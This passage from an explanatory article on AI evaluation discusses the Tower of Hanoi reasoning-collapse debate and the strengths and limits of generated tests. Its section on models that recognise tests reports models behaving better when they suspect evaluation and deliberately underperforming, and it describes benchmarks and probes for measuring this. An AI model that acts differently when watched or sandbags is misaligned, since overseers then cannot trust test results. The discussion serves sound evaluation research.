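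Lawsen also blamed limits on output length. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks require about 41,000 tokens and 13 require about 82,000, but most of the models could write only 64,000. The limit can't explain failure at eight disks, which take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In one replication, a model stopped partway through its list of moves and wrote that this was to avoid making the answer too long.

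Output length may explain some of the models' failures, but it doesn't explain all of them. In the revised Apple paper, the first illegal move on eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles typically came around move 40 of 255. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, it still began to fail at around eight disks.

Another possible explanation is an occasional slip. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, it solves an n-disk puzzle without a mistake with probability

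p^(2ⁿ − 1).

For p = 0.99, this is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. Accuracy would appear to collapse even though the model was using the same method with the same reliability. In that case, though, the first mistake should come after a similar number of moves in any sufficiently large puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Larger puzzles seem to have made individual moves less reliable, or changed how the model chose them.

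Instead of a long list of moves, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. This shows that the models could state the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out. Writing this program is also a standard exercise, so they could have recalled the answer.

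The wording of a prompt can also change the task. The Apple researchers asked for the shortest solution to their block-stacking puzzle but accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a valid one, and a model that followed the instructions may have failed while attempting it.

The original results are convincing evidence that the tested models couldn't reliably carry out a few hundred simple moves in text, but much weaker evidence that the models couldn't reason. A person who understands the Tower of Hanoi might also lose track around move 40.

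Later models solve harder problems before they fail, so the point of collapse in 2025 was not a fixed limit of this type of model. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro did best overall and was reliable up to the fifth or sixth difficulty level on most of them. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on block-stacking problems, even in a disguised form.

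Tools can make an even larger difference. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models failed on very deep problems without tools but stayed much more reliable when they could write and run code. It made sense for Shojaee and colleagues to exclude tools, because they wanted to measure the models' own reasoning, but a developer who plans to deploy a model with code execution should also test it with those tools.

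A developer can check for impossible tasks by having a program attempt the same test. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of generated environments for agents that do scientific research, uses such a program as an *oracle*. On tasks with eight stages, a strong model solved 8 of 14 and the oracle solved 13. Fourteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but if the oracle doesn't use information that the model lacks, impossible tasks can't account for most of the model's failures.

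### Models that recognise a test

Even a solvable, unambiguous test can mislead if the model recognises it and changes its behaviour. A verified success on a hard task still shows that the model is capable of it. But the test may not show the model's *propensity*, or what it tends to do. A thousand honest answers in a test don't show that the model will be honest with customers, unless it behaves the same way in both settings.

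Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test scenarios. It misbehaves at rate t when it recognises a test and at rate d when it doesn't. The test will then show misbehaviour at the rate

at + (1 − a)d.

If a is 0.8, t is 1% and d is 10%, the observed rate is 2.8%. The rate in real use will be 10% if the model never suspects a test. A model that recognizes a test can also deliberately underperform, which lowers its capability score.

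*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can recognise tests when asked. The researchers showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Li and colleagues also describe a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

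These measurements can also contain spurious cues. When six models judged real-use transcripts involving six different models, all of them rated the Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts as the least like a test. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings.

The type of task is another possible cue. About 76% of the evaluation transcripts were chats rather than agentic tasks, compared with 56% of the real ones. A judge using only task type could reach an AUROC of 0.60. The models did much better, but some of their success may come from such differences between the two sets of transcripts.

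Whether a model appears to recognize a test also depends on how it is asked. For some transcripts from tests of software engineering and office work, GPT-5.4 usually said that they came from a test but almost never said that the motivation was to measure performance. It could apparently see a practical task inside an evaluation, so a single number for "recognition" doesn't capture the difference between these answers.

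A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore measures prompted and unprompted recognition separately. According to Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one set of 2025 tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training.

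These figures are lower bounds, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked at activations instead and found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a probe may detect a difference in style that the model never interprets as a sign of testing.

According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a model can recognize a test by rigid formatting, such as multiple-choice options and formal questions, or by questions it remembers from well-known benchmarks. As the title indicates, larger models rely less on format and more on context, so making a prompt look less like an exam may do less to hide a test from them than from smaller models.

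The AISI case study distinguishes cues in the environment from cues in the task. A developer can make file names and tools more realistic, and the institute compared its scenarios with its own staff's use of a coding agent. But a dangerous job that nobody would currently give a model could be good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the files are.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers strengthened or suppressed internal directions linked to recognising tests, and safety-relevant behaviour changed. These experiments altered the model rather than the scenario, so they don't show how much a more realistic scenario would change behaviour. To test this directly, researchers could give models the same opportunity to misbehave in a crude scenario and a realistic one,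 check that models recognise the realistic one as a test less often, and compare what they do.

### The case for generated tests

Researchers can use generated tests to answer questions that other tests can't, because the designer can know the right answers exactly, including ones that would be hard to collect. Vafa and colleagues could check the force on every planet because their simulator used a known law. With ordinary text or photographs, they might have seen only the model's excellent predictions.

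A generator can also produce new items after a model's training ends, which is useful because published tests leak into training data. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, while models did worse, which suggests that the models may have seen some of the 2024 problems.

Generated tasks also make difficulty easier to control. A benchmark of collected questions might show that a model gets 70% right, while generated Tower of Hanoi puzzles can show that it succeeds with five disks and fails with eight. The designer can then change one thing at a time, such as the number of disks, the wording or the permitted tools, to find out which causes the failure. Collected examples rarely come in pairs that differ in only one respect, so most of the strong evidence about shortcuts comes from generated or deliberately altered data.

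Tests made of real examples also come from a sampling procedure, but usually nobody can rerun it. If crowd workers left a cue in a dataset, researchers can't ask the same workers to write it again with only that cue removed, whereas a developer who generates the test with a program can remove the cue and run the program again. She can also test rare or dangerous situations, such as an agent with an opportunity to steal money, without waiting for them to happen.

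These advantages are greatest for tasks with exact rules. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover a narrow part of reasoning and that many fields have no program that can check each step. A generated test of legal advice, for example, would depend on someone's judgement of what good advice is.

### What several generators can support

For a claim about generators in general, the sample size is the number of generators, not the number of items. Suppose a developer draws g of them at random from all those the claim covers, and the model passes on every one. She can then be 95% confident that the share on which it would fail is below

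1 − 0.05^(1/g).

This bound is 78% for two generators, 45% for five and 26% for ten. Reducing it to 5% would take 59 generators. Developers don't choose generators at random, and programs written by the same person, or prompts given to the same language model, probably share patterns, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

A set of generators is usually more useful if a suspected cue is related to the answer differently in each. For example, having many rules should make a puzzle likely to be true in one generator and likely to be false in another, and should have no effect in a third. A model that does equally well on puzzles of the same difficulty from all three probably isn't relying on the number of rules. If the generators also vary the other known cues and cover the whole range of puzzle sizes, the results can support the claim that the model can solve puzzles of those sizes.

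Scores on generated puzzles can't establish how well a model solves larger puzzles or reasons in ordinary language. The developer needs to test those abilities directly, just as researchers had to use competition problems to find out whether logic-puzzle training improved mathematics. Even several generated scenarios can't establish how a model behaves in real use if the model recognises all of them as tests.

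When a model's scores differ between task generators, the developer has to find out why before deciding which score to use, and averaging the scores would hide the difference. If the generators differ in their cues, the lowest score is the most informative about whether the model relies on a shortcut. If they differ only in format, the highest score is better evidence of what the model can do, provided that the easier format still requires the same ability.
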